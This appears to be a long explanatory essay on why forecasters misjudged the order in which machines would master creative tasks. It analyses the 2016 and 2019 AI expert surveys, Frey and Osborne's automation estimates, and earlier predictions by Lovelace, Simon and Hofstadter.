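# Why Forecasters Misjudged Which Creative Tasks Machines Would Master First

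## What does it mean for a machine to master a creative task?

Generative models are computer programs that learn patterns from many examples and produce new items like them. They can now turn a written request into an image, prose, code, a song or a video. Long before this was possible, economists, engineers and machine-learning researchers tried to forecast which kinds of human work machines would take on and when, and they tended to put creative work near the end.

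Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his blog post *DALL•E 2* that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical labor first, then cognitive labor, and then "maybe someday" it would do creative work. He added, "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order." The post is undated, but it opens with that day's launch of the image generator DALL-E 2, which Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, reported on 6 April 2022.

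Altman once held the older view. In 2014, when he ran the startup fund Y Combinator, he told a Wall Street Journal conference that computers were still "nowhere near" handling cases that call for empathy, creativity or judgment. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) compares that remark with what he told the same conference nine years later: "Creativity has been easier for AI than people thought." His change of mind is weak evidence of what others expected, and so is a summary of "conventional wisdom" that he wrote after the surprise. Surveys and studies from the time are better evidence, but interpreting them requires some care about what "order" and "mastery" mean.

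### Two meanings of "order"

Altman's statement compares creative work, such as drawing and writing, with other work, such as driving, cleaning and bookkeeping. Testing it requires evidence from outside the arts, because a machine that painted well in 2022 upsets the expected order only if machines still struggled with physical work then. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of that order. The machine-learning researchers surveyed for it in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee some years before a machine could write a good school essay.

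A different claim concerns the order in which machines would master creative media, such as images before prose or code before music. Altman touched on this in the same post when he noted that Copilot, a programming assistant, was "still very far from being able to create a full program", whereas DALL-E 2 could already produce a complete work. That comparison puts images ahead of code, and its truth doesn't depend on whether robots could already do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

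Forecasters could be wrong about either of the two claims and right about the other. Someone who expected machines to drive trucks first and make art last, but who ranked the five media correctly, made a large mistake about art as a whole and none about the order within it. Someone else might have foreseen that art would come early but wrongly expected music before pictures. Saying that "the forecasters got creativity backwards" does not distinguish between these mistakes.

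A creative task here means producing an image, a piece of prose, a program, a piece of music or a video on request, so programming counts, though many people would not have counted it. *SAM ALTMAN* (Ivanov, 2023) transcribes a spoken version of Altman's argument that has four stages instead of three: physical labor, some cognitive labor, "really hard cognitive labor" such as programming, and finally creativity. In that order, a machine that programs early is a surprise about cognitive labor and has no bearing on creativity. Any finding about creative work as a whole should therefore hold with code left out, and if it doesn't, it is mostly a finding about code.

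### How the programs produce their work

Two methods account for much of what generative models make, and neither has a separate component for creativity.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a small unit of text, often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each of the many thousands of tokens in its fixed vocabulary. After "She poured the tea into the", it might give "cup" 60 percent, "pot" 10 percent and "piano" almost nothing. The program then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end. To train the model, developers run it over a vast amount of human writing, compare its probabilities at each point with the token that actually came next, and adjust its internal numbers to make that token more probable.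 Further training favors answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, which turns the text predictor into a program that carries out requests. Source code is also text, so a model writes programs by the same process it uses to write poems.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. To train one, developers add random noise to real pictures over many steps until only noise is left, which *Generative Models* (2026) calls the forward process. The network receives a noisy picture, along with how far the process has gone, and estimates the noise in it. Training shrinks the gap between this estimate and the noise the developers added, a formulation that *Image Generation Models* (2026) traces to the work of Ho and colleagues. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure random noise and repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025),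 in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the result as a refinement from coarse to fine, with rough structure appearing before detail. The user's request enters through what they call guidance, an extra push at each step toward pictures that fit the request. In one common version, the network makes two estimates, one with the request and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference. The repeated passes make the method slower than a program that produces its picture in a single pass.

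The same procedure can produce sound or video instead of a still image. Methods are not strictly tied to one medium, since some image generators also work token by token.

### Four thresholds

Suppose someone had forecast in 2016 that machines would master music within ten years. Whether the forecast came true depends on the standard for mastery, and at least four are in common use.

The lowest standard is that the work is *usable*, meaning that the person who asked for it can use it as intended without redoing it. A work is *indistinguishable* from human work if people in a blind test, where nobody tells them which items a machine made, do no better than guessing. It is *preferred* if people in such a test like it more than the human work beside it. It is *commercially successful* if it sells, charts or draws a large audience in competition with human work. A work can meet these standards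 in almost any order; for example, a listener may recognize the machine's song at once and still like it better.

Music shows how much the date of mastery can depend on the test used. If the test is usability, one sign is that people release machine-made tracks. The French streaming service Deezer (2025) has run a detector for fully machine-made tracks since the beginning of 2025. It reported that uploads of these tracks rose steadily to about 50,000 a day by November, or 34 percent of everything it received. Deezer also believes that their main purpose is fraud, with fake plays collecting royalties. A track can serve that purpose even if no one ever hears it, so the upload count is a generous measure of usability.

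*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (June 2025) surveyed listeners' preferences, and songs from the commercial generator Suno scored well above the human recordings in MTG-Jamendo, the study's reference collection. However, MTG-Jamendo consists of freely licensed tracks, which are an easier comparison than current chart music.

The study usually cited to show that people can't tell machine-made music from human music is a poll that the research company Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025. Ipsos played three tracks, two of them machine-made, to 9,000 adults in eight countries, and 97 percent failed to tell which were which. If passing meant labeling all three tracks correctly, about one respondent in eight would have passed by guessing at random, but only 3 percent passed. Either many listeners took the machine-made songs for human ones rather than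 guessing, or Deezer counted failure in some other way. Its release does not give the rule for passing.

Results also depend on the test design. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played listeners pairs of songs, one human and one from Suno, and asked which was which. Listeners told them apart more reliably when the two songs were similar, which is probably the opposite of what most readers would expect. A plausible reason is that when genre and mood match, listeners can focus on the voice and production, which were the cues participants mentioned.

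Machine-made music succeeded on some charts earlier than on others. In November 2025 DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) counted machine-made acts among the most-streamed artists on Spotify. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) identified "Rubberz", by a Los Angeles rapper, as the first AI-generated song to enter the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart; it was at number 58 by 4 August 2026. The evidence was good. A detector from Treblo, the company whose software apparently made the song, rated the file "Very likely Treblo", and a co-founder all but confirmed it. Three days later Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*, reported that the artist had admitted using AI after months of denial. The song's sales therefore reflect more than the music, because it carried an established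 performer's name and much of its audience had heard him insist that it was human work.

The start of Deezer's count and "Rubberz" are about nineteen months apart. Each date shows only that machines had met the standard by then, and they may have done so well before. A stricter standard moves the date again. Grace and colleagues asked about a song good enough for the US Top 40, and number 58 falls outside that range.

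The survey's forecasts for prose show the same effect. The median respondent expected machines to take 9.6 years to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, and 33 years to write a novel or short story that could make the New York Times best-seller list. The gap reflects both length and the threshold for success, and the answers don't show how much each contributed. The essay forecast is a reason to doubt that researchers thought prose harder than music, which is what one might conclude from comparing only the best-seller and pop-song forecasts.

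### Capability, use and jobs

Altman's 2022 sentence also combines two kinds of forecast. He wrote that AI would first "impact" physical labor and might someday be able to "do" creative work. Doing the work is a capability, which requires only that some system can produce it. An impact on labor also requires someone to build a product, people to adopt it, and employers to change whom they pay.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, divide this sequence into stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses coding as an example. The language model is the capability and an AI code editor is the product. Early adoption is individuals making simple apps with the editor, and the last stage, adaptation, would be extremely personalized software. The delays can be long even when the product has no technical obstacles.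 In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that nearly a year after the release of "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Use jumped when OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to them automatically.

Deezer's figures show the same gap in music. In the month it announced that 97 percent of people could not pick out machine-made songs, those songs made up about a third of new uploads and about 0.5 percent of listening. Up to 70 percent of those plays were fraudulent, so genuine listening may have been as low as 0.15 percent. Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations, so the low share partly reflects company policy. Still, a forecaster who correctly predicted that machines would make convincing songs by that autumn would have been badly wrong to predict that audiences would switch to them.

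Readers have often mistaken forecasts of what is technically possible for forecasts of what will happen. The best-known case is the 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) protested that the figure described what was technically possible over an unspecified number of years, and that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would be lost.

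Respondents may also confuse tasks with jobs. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached even odds after 45 years. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the answer was 122 years. Both questions asked when such machines could be built, not when employers would adopt them, so the two answers should have been close. Mentioning occupations seems to have pushed the date back by 77 years, which is a reason to be careful with any forecast that names a job when it means a task.

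Job losses are also the hardest of the three outcomes to check afterwards. Fortune (2026) quoted Altman in March as saying that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, "whether or not it really is about AI". If an illustration studio closes, the cause may be an image generator, a lost client or a weak economy, and the owner's account isn't enough to establish which.

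## What did machine-learning researchers forecast before 2020?

The fullest record of what AI researchers expected is the survey that Grace and colleagues ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) answered. They left the subject out of the invitation so that it would not especially attract people with strong views on the future of AI. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents, and their work had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but chance alone would rarely produce gaps of that size, so the answers probably lean slightly toward junior researchers.

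### The tasks

One part of the survey asked when machines would reach 32 milestones. Each researcher received four of them at random, according to the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a longer account of the results from AI Impacts, a research project where two of the survey's authors worked. Between 24 and 52 people therefore considered each milestone, and a computer vision specialist was as likely as an audio researcher to be asked about pop songs.

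The survey defined a task as feasible if any of the best-funded labs could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not a lab would choose to. A forecast could therefore come true even if no one built such a system or sold what it produced.

Five of the 32 count as creative tasks, and their exact wording matters:

- **Code.** The machine had to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", quicksort being a standard way to sort a list. It would receive only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work.
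- **Essay.** An essay for a high-school history class had to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". The sample question was how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution.
- **Imitation song.** The song had to pass for new work by a particular artist, for example one "that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift".
- **Hit song.** The song had to be "good enough to reach the US Top 40", and the machine had to deliver it as a finished audio file. A score for human musicians would not do.
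- **Bestseller.** A novel or short story had to be "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list".

The code is a classroom exercise, perhaps a page long, that only has to work and read well, whereas the imitation song has to fool experts. A forecast that machines would write the code 25 years before the bestseller therefore doesn't show that researchers thought programming was easier than prose.

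The table sets the creative tasks beside some physical and mathematical ones. All waiting times run from 2016.

| Task | People asked | Aggregate forecast (years) | Median wait for an even chance (years) | Median chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 30 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 55% |
| Write simple Python code | 36 | 8.2 | 10 | 50% |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 35 | 8.4 | 10 | 57.5% |
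| Write a high-school history essay | 42 | 9.6 | 7 | 25% |
| Produce a song that passes for a named artist's | 41 | 10.8 | 10 | 60% |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 38 | 11.4 | 10 | 27.5% |
| Make a video of a filmed scene from a new angle | 42 | 11.6 | 10 | 50% |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 28 | 11.8 | 10 | 30% |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 27 | 33 | 30 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 45 | 33.8 | 35 | 5% |
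| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 31 | 43.4 | 50 | 5% |

The aggregate forecast comes from Grace and colleagues' paper, and the last two columns come from AI Impacts. To compute the aggregate, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth rising curve to the three points each person had given, such as the dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The curve gives that person's probability that the task will be feasible by any given year. They then averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. The paper calls this figure a median, but it is the midpoint of an averaged curve and can differ from the middle respondent's answer. For the essay, the two groups of raw answers suggest 7 years and about 20 years, while the aggregate is 9.6 years.

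### Where creative work stood

If these researchers had shared the conventional wisdom that Altman described, they would have expected machines to master the physical tasks in the table first and the creative ones last. They did expect laundry well before every creative task, but the other two physical tasks fit the pattern less well. They expected a robot to assemble LEGO only about a year before a machine could write the essay, and they expected a machine to produce a hit song slightly before a robot could win a footrace. Leaving out code changes little, since laundry and LEGO still come before the essay, the songs and the novel, and the race still comes after all of these except the novel.

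The long waits were for a bestselling novel and for advanced mathematics, which few people would call an art. Researchers expected machines to master creative work somewhat later than simple manual work, but they did not expect all of it to come last. They also gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, so their 33-year forecast for the novel reflected a judgment about that task, or about bestseller lists, rather than an expectation that AI would advance slowly.

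Comparisons with whole occupations are less reliable, because researchers tend to give later dates when a question mentions occupations. The paper's abstract lists truck driving (2027) and a bestselling book (2049) together, but the truck date came from a separate set of questions about jobs, and AI Impacts warns against comparing dates between the two sets. Folding laundry is a better comparison for the songs and the essay, since all of their dates came from the same kind of question.

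The survey also asked some respondents to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. Among those who then gave dates, the median forecast was a 50% chance of full automation within 100 years. That figure combines forecasts for all the occupations people named, so it doesn't show how many respondents chose artists or writers.

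### Two ways of asking

Grace and colleagues asked every forecasting question in one of two ways. Some respondents got the fixed-probabilities framing and stated how many years it would take until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others got the fixed-years framing and stated how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two framings are logically interchangeable, so someone who answers ten years for a 50 percent chance should also put the chance within ten years at 50 percent.

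For the Top 40 song, the answers depended on how the question was framed. Researchers who gave dates expected a 50 percent chance within 10 years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance within 10 years at only 27.5 percent, and their median didn't reach 50 percent until 20 years.

Different people answered the two versions. For the song, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that 20 people supplied dates and 18 supplied probabilities. The dates for an even chance ranged from 2 to 50 years away. The probabilities of success within ten years ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with the middle half of answers between 12 and 78 percent. With so much disagreement in such small groups, luck could explain much of the gap on any single task. However, AI Impacts found the same tendency across most of the tasks and occupations, which is hard to attribute to luck.

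It does not hold for every creative task:

- For the essay the effect was larger than for the hit song. The date was 7 years, but the chance within 10 years was only 25 percent.
- For the novel the date was 30 years. The probabilities were 1 percent within 10 years, 25 percent within 20 and 62.5 percent within 50, which implies an even chance after roughly 40.
- For Python code the two framings agreed exactly, at 10 years and 50 percent.
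- For the imitation song the effect ran slightly the other way, with a date of 10 years and a chance within 10 years of 60 percent.

Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence on which framing produces better forecasts, so they combined the two. This is reasonable for a headline date, but it hides how weak the survey's evidence is on the order of the media. Researchers who gave dates put the essay first among the five creative tasks, with code and both songs tied three years behind. Researchers who gave probabilities put the imitation song first, code second, and the essay fourth, just behind the hit song. Both groups put the novel last.

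The order in the aggregate column is less precise than it looks because it depends partly on how the forecasts were averaged. Python code and the video task have the same median date and the same median ten-year probability, yet their aggregate forecasts are 3.4 years apart. The aggregate forecasts for all the creative tasks except the novel are within about that distance of one another. Asking the question or averaging the answers differently could therefore reverse the apparent finding that researchers in 2016 expected code before prose, or prose before music.

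Researchers also seem to have been unaware of how much they disagreed. When AI Impacts asked respondents how much they thought their views on the date of human-level AI differed from the typical AI researcher's, more than half chose "not much". Yet the aggregate forecast was 30 years among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America.

### The missing question about pictures

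None of the 32 milestones involved making a still picture or making a video from a description. The survey's image tasks mostly asked a machine to recognize things. One task was to sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes, and another was to recognize an object, such as a platypus, elsewhere after seeing a single labeled photograph of one.

The task closest to visual creation involved video. A machine would see a short film of a place, build a three-dimensional model of it, and then produce "a realistic video of the same scene from a substantially different angle", such as a walk through the same house along another path. This is reconstruction, because the original footage determines most of what the new video must contain. A machine that generates video from a text description must also invent the scene. The 11.6-year forecast therefore should not be treated as a forecast of text-to-video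 generation, still less of image generation.

Grace and colleagues knew about programs that generate images when they wrote their survey. A note to the platypus task cites work on "generative tasks", including a 2016 paper on deep generative models. They developed their questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers, but the final list has no picture-making task. Either nobody they interviewed proposed one, or the proposal was dropped. The list does include writing a bestselling novel and producing original mathematics, which respondents placed decades away, so remoteness can't have been a reason to leave a task out.

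The best survey of machine-learning researchers from the period contains no forecast for images, which are central to the story that forecasters got creativity backwards. This limits what anyone can conclude about the order in which researchers expected machines to master different creative media.

### The surveys of 2018 and 2019

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked about the overall pace of automation. They approached randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. The median respondent judged that AI could already do 21.5 percent of the tasks people are paid to do, and expected 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. The survey had no creative milestones, so it doesn't show whether respondents expected that 60 percent to include illustration or songwriting. The answers do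 confirm that researchers expected rapid change, but they ranged from almost nothing to almost everything, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues see little value in the percentages as quantitative forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues returned to specific milestones in a 2019 survey. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the two conferences Grace and colleagues had used, and their main forecasts come from 296 researchers. Most answered in September and October 2019, but because of a technical fault, some completed a corrected version in March 2020.

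The new survey made several of the creative tasks harder. The school essay became a ten-page essay for a college class. The bestseller question dropped the short story and kept only the novel, and the novel and the hit song now had to reach their charts, whereas before they only had to be good enough to do so. Zhang and colleagues also replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", which is easier to check but requires somebody to do the work. As they point out, if the 2019 group gave a later date for a task, the stricter wording may be the only reason, but an earlier date means that the group was more optimistic.

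The most striking change was in the forecast for when a machine could write a bestseller. Zhang and colleagues report that the date for an even chance moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in theirs. Grace and colleagues had reported 2049 from the same 2016 answers. The two figures for 2016 differ by ten years only because the papers combine individual forecasts differently.

Both papers first fit a gamma distribution, a curve defined by one number for shape and one for scale, to each person's answers. Grace and colleagues then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues took the median shape and the median scale across all respondents and drew a single curve from those two medians.

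The results differ because a few optimists can raise the average probability for the early years while barely changing the median. Suppose three researchers' probability curves have the same simple shape and reach 50 percent after 5, 30 and 40 years. The median method gives 30 years. Averaging the curves gives about 17, because by then the first researcher is about 90 percent sure that the task is feasible, which raises the average. Something similar probably happened with the novel. Among the 12 people who gave probabilities for it in 2016, the median chance within ten years was 1 percent, but at least one person put it at 70 percent.

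Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the median method produces more accurate forecasts. They also publish the results under the old averaging method, which gives 2049.5 for the 2016 answers and 2034.8 for the 2019 answers. The forecast date for the bestseller therefore moved about 15 years earlier under the averaging method and about 25 years earlier under the median method. Comparing the original 2049 with the new 2034 mixes the two methods, but it gives nearly the same shift as the averaging method because the methods almost agree on the 2019 data.

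How much the forecast for a hit song changed depends on the method. The median method moves the date from 2038.9 to 2031.2, so the paper describes researchers as more optimistic about a Top 40 song. Under the averaging method, the date barely changes, from 2027.9 to 2028.0.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language processing, such as the transformer, the neural-network design used in later language models, may explain the new date for the bestseller. This is plausible but not well supported. If two groups of this size held the same views, a difference at least as large as the one in the bestseller forecasts would still occur about 5.5 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The forecast for the Putnam mathematics contest shifted the most, by 29 years. The forecast for the history essay moved slightly later, even though better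 language models should have helped with an essay as directly as with a novel, but the stricter wording of the essay question may have hidden some optimism.

The essay forecasts also offer a clue to the framing effect. Between the two surveys, the median time until an even chance of success rose from 7 years to 10, while the median chance of success within ten years rose from 25 percent to 85. Respondents asked for a date seem to have become more cautious, and those asked for a probability far more confident. The laundry forecasts changed in the same way, from 5.5 years to 10 and from 55 percent to 80. The most likely explanation is a change to the questionnaire. In 2016 it asked about periods of 10, 20 and 50 years, so ten years was the shortest. In 2019 it asked about 1, 5 and 10 years, so ten was the longest. Respondents may have given a low probability for the first period and moved toward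 certainty by the last, whatever the periods were.

Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the 352 people from the first survey, and 41 of them gave milestone forecasts that could be compared across the two years. Their forecasts showed no significant overall shift. Seven had forecast the history essay milestone in both surveys, and under the median method their forecast moved from 2025 to 2034, though they too faced the harder version. Only one researcher had forecast the bestseller milestone both times, giving it an even chance within 50 years in 2016 and within 70 years in 2019.

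## What did economists, computing pioneers and the public expect?

Predictions about machines and art are much older than surveys of machine-learning researchers, and the earliest concern music. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could work on things other than numbers, as long as exact rules described how those things relate to one another. For example, if the relations between pitched sounds in harmony could be expressed as such rules, the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any complexity or length.

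She gave no date and did not compare music with painting or poetry, so this is a claim about what is possible and not quite a forecast. Her condition probably explains why she thought of music. Teachers of harmony and counterpoint had long written down step-by-step rules for students, while novelists had nothing so exact.

### Music within ten years

In the 1950s a computer did roughly what Lovelace had described. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson programmed the ILLIAC, a machine at the University of Illinois, to compose a string quartet called the *Illiac Suite*. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts*, the program generated notes more or less at random, using probabilities that depended on the preceding notes, and kept only those that followed classical rules of harmony and counterpoint.

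In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon said that a competent judge had found the ILLIAC computer's music "aesthetically interesting". Simon and Newell were two of the founders of AI research, and Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints long extracts from the lecture. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be the world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

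Music is the only art on the list. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The music prediction is harder to judge, because Simon did not say how many critics had to approve, and one judge had already responded favorably when he made it. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That verdict makes sense only if the predictions are judged on the direction of progress rather than the ten-year deadline.

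Music was thus the art that people interested in computing turned to first, though neither Lovelace nor Simon ranked it against the others. Their optimism was not typical of scientists. *Computer Models of Creativity* notes that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, often remembered as the birth of AI, listed creativity among the field's aims, but that many otherwise hard-headed scientists doubted or flatly denied that a computer could ever be creative.

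### Hofstadter and the Chopin mazurka

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would write music with new kinds of beauty "for a long time". Some people had suggested that a cheap, mass-produced music box might soon turn out the pieces that Chopin or Bach would have written had they lived longer. Hofstadter called this suggestion "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit".

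Hofstadter made a similar guess about chess. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reread the book when Deep Blue was in the news, quotes his prediction that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Davis observed that events had thoroughly disproved this. In both cases Hofstadter seems to have assumed that a machine would need something like a whole mind to perform at the highest level.

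Hofstadter changed his mind about machine-composed music before most people had reason to. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he recalls coming across a mazurka in the style of Chopin in 1995. Its composer was Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program that the music professor David Cope had been developing since 1981. Hofstadter played the piece several times at the piano and was "truly shaken" because it seemed to express something.

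EMI chops a composer's existing pieces into fragments and recombines them under two main constraints. Each voice has to flow from note to note much as it does in the originals, and each fragment has to sit at a similar place in the overall form. EMI's output persuaded Hofstadter, but its design did not strike him as new or especially promising, and he admitted that he would have paid little attention if he had only read about it.

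He then tested it on audiences. When he played short two-voice pieces, about two-thirds of listeners usually picked out the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty took EMI's mazurka for Chopin and the real Chopin for the machine's. These were informal votes on a few short pieces, and Eastman was the most dramatic of many lectures. They show that a close imitation could pass for human work under favorable conditions, even with experts, but not that a program could compose whatever somebody asked for. EMI needed existing Chopin pieces to cut up before it could write in his style.

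Hofstadter had thought of music as "the last thing that would tumble" as AI advanced, because he focused on its emotional depth. Lovelace and Simon had focused on its rules, so it seemed to them an obvious early candidate for machines to master.

### Frey and Osborne's estimate

Economists approached the question by studying jobs. Their best-known attempt is *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the source of the 47 percent estimate. Economists had generally modeled computers as replacing routine work and assisting people with the rest. Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, thought this model was out of date. They argued that, with enough data, machines could take over almost any task unless it required a human ability that engineers could not yet reproduce. They called these abilities engineering bottlenecks and named three: perception and manipulation,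 as in handling irregular objects in a cluttered room; creative intelligence; and social intelligence.

To turn this into numbers, they and a group of machine-learning researchers first labeled 70 occupations by hand, drawing on a workshop at Oxford. They read job descriptions from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do each job's tasks, given enough data. They gave a job a 1 only if they thought all its tasks could be automated, and otherwise a 0. They skipped any jobs they were unsure about.

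Next they described each occupation by nine O\*NET scores, which rate how much of an ability the work requires. Two scores, originality and knowledge of the fine arts, stood for creative intelligence. Three covered perception and manipulation, such as finger dexterity, and four covered social intelligence, such as negotiation.

Finally, Frey and Osborne trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to label new ones. It learned a smooth function *f* of the nine scores, so jobs with similar scores get similar values. The formula 1/(1 + e^−f) converts each value into a probability. An *f* of 0 gives 50 percent, and an *f* of 3 gives about 95 percent. They applied the classifier to all 702 occupations in their data and called any job above 70 percent high risk. Those jobs made up 47 percent of American employment.

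| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 1.5% |
| Multimedia artists and animators | 1.5% |
| Photographers | 2.1% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Software developers, systems | 13% |
| Film and video editors | 31% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
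| Heavy truck drivers | 79% |
| Technical writers | 89% |

The probabilities look more precise than they are. To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne repeatedly trained it on half the labels and compared its predictions with the other half. Given one job they had labeled automatable and one they had not, it gave the first a higher probability about 89 percent of the time. This shows that their judgments followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct, since nobody could yet check them against what machines went on to do.

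Technical writers are the only occupation in the table that anyone labeled. Of the jobs that the US classification groups under art and design, Frey and Osborne labeled just one, fashion designers, as not automatable. The figure for novelists is therefore the classifier's estimate, not an expert's opinion about whether a computer could write a novel. The estimate combines the job's nine scores with a pattern that the classifier learned largely from other kinds of work, including that of surgeons, clergy and lawyers.

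### What the estimate implied about order

Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. Transport, factory and office jobs would be automated in a first wave, and later progress would depend on how fast engineers overcame the bottlenecks. They thought it unlikely that highly creative occupations would be automated "in the next decades" unless someone found a way to spell out human creative values for a computer. Altman later called this order conventional wisdom. Machine-learning researchers drew a much less stark contrast three years after Frey and Osborne, putting the school essay and the pop songs only a few years behind folding laundry.

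Some of the starkness came from the classifier. Frey and Osborne noted that most homes contain irregular objects and cluttered spaces that get in a robot's way. They labeled the job of maids and housekeeping cleaners as not automatable, and did the same for waiters. But the classifier, which they had designed to correct what looked like labeling mistakes, gave the cleaners a 69 percent chance of automation and the waiters 94 percent. For these two jobs at least, the human judges thought automation less likely than the published numbers suggest.

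The study says very little about which creative medium machines would master first. Its figures for composers, writers and fine artists are within three percentage points of one another. Composers also share a category with music directors, who lead human performers, so their low figure may owe as much to social skills as to composing. Prose is split between authors at 3.8 percent and technical writers at 89 percent, and code is spread across three job titles from 4 to 48 percent. Depending on which job titles are compared, the figures could support the claim that Frey and Osborne expected machines to master code before prose, or the reverse.

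"The Future of Employment" predicted that large databases of code might eventually allow algorithms to learn to write programs from a person's specification, and that this approach would probably come to surpass human programmers. This fairly describes what language models later did. Yet the paper's table gave application developers a 4.2 percent probability of automation, the same as painters. None of the nine scores used to calculate that probability measured how many examples of a job's output a machine could learn from, so the calculation did not reflect the prediction about code.

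### The claim that creative work is safe

Two years later Frey and Osborne joined Hasan Bakhshi of Nesta, a British innovation charity, to study creative jobs. *Creativity vs. Robots* (Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne, 2015) used the same kind of classifier to estimate how likely each occupation was to be creative. They trained it on 59 American occupations that matched the British government's list of creative jobs and 61 that they judged uncreative. They counted an occupation as highly creative if its probability was above 70 percent. By this measure, 21 percent of American workers and 24 percent of British workers had highly creative jobs.

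Bakhshi and colleagues then compared these results with the earlier automation probabilities. In the United States, 86 percent of highly creative workers were at low or no risk of automation, as were 87 percent in the United Kingdom. No highly creative job in either country was at high risk. They took this as support for the hypothesis that creativity is a key bottleneck to automation.

The inverse relation between creativity and automation risk was weaker support than it looked, because both sets of results relied partly on the same job scores for originality and fine arts. The classifier used these scores to judge whether an occupation was creative, while in the automation probabilities they stood for an ability that machines supposedly lacked. Some inverse relation was therefore close to guaranteed. It was not wholly automatic, since the government's list and the Oxford labels were drawn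 up separately, but the comparison contained no new evidence about what a computer could write or draw.

The choice of occupations also made a difference. In a post for Nesta, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne reported that the 30 occupations on the official British list had an average automation probability of 29 percent, just inside the low-risk band. They still concluded that places specializing in creative work were most likely to prosper in the 21st century. In a companion policy paper, *The Creative Economy and the Future of Employment* (2015), Bakhshi and Windsor argued that the UK needed a million new creative jobs by 2030.

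Press coverage dropped most of the qualifications. The finding that 86 percent of a group were at "low or no risk" became an unqualified assurance in the headline of Sherman (2015), *‘Highly creative’ professionals won’t lose their jobs to robots, study finds*. In the article, Bakhshi lists computer programmers alongside artists and musicians as having "a very high degree of resistance to automation", although the 2013 study had put programmers' risk of automation at 48 percent. Sherman did report one exception, which was that software had already begun to replace journalists who mostly rewrote financial statements.

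Others stated the view as a claim about machines as well as jobs. In 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, told a TED audience that creative jobs were protected because AI could optimize but not create. His claim is bolder than Bakhshi's and easier to refute, because a program that produces a good original illustration counts against it even if no illustrator loses work.

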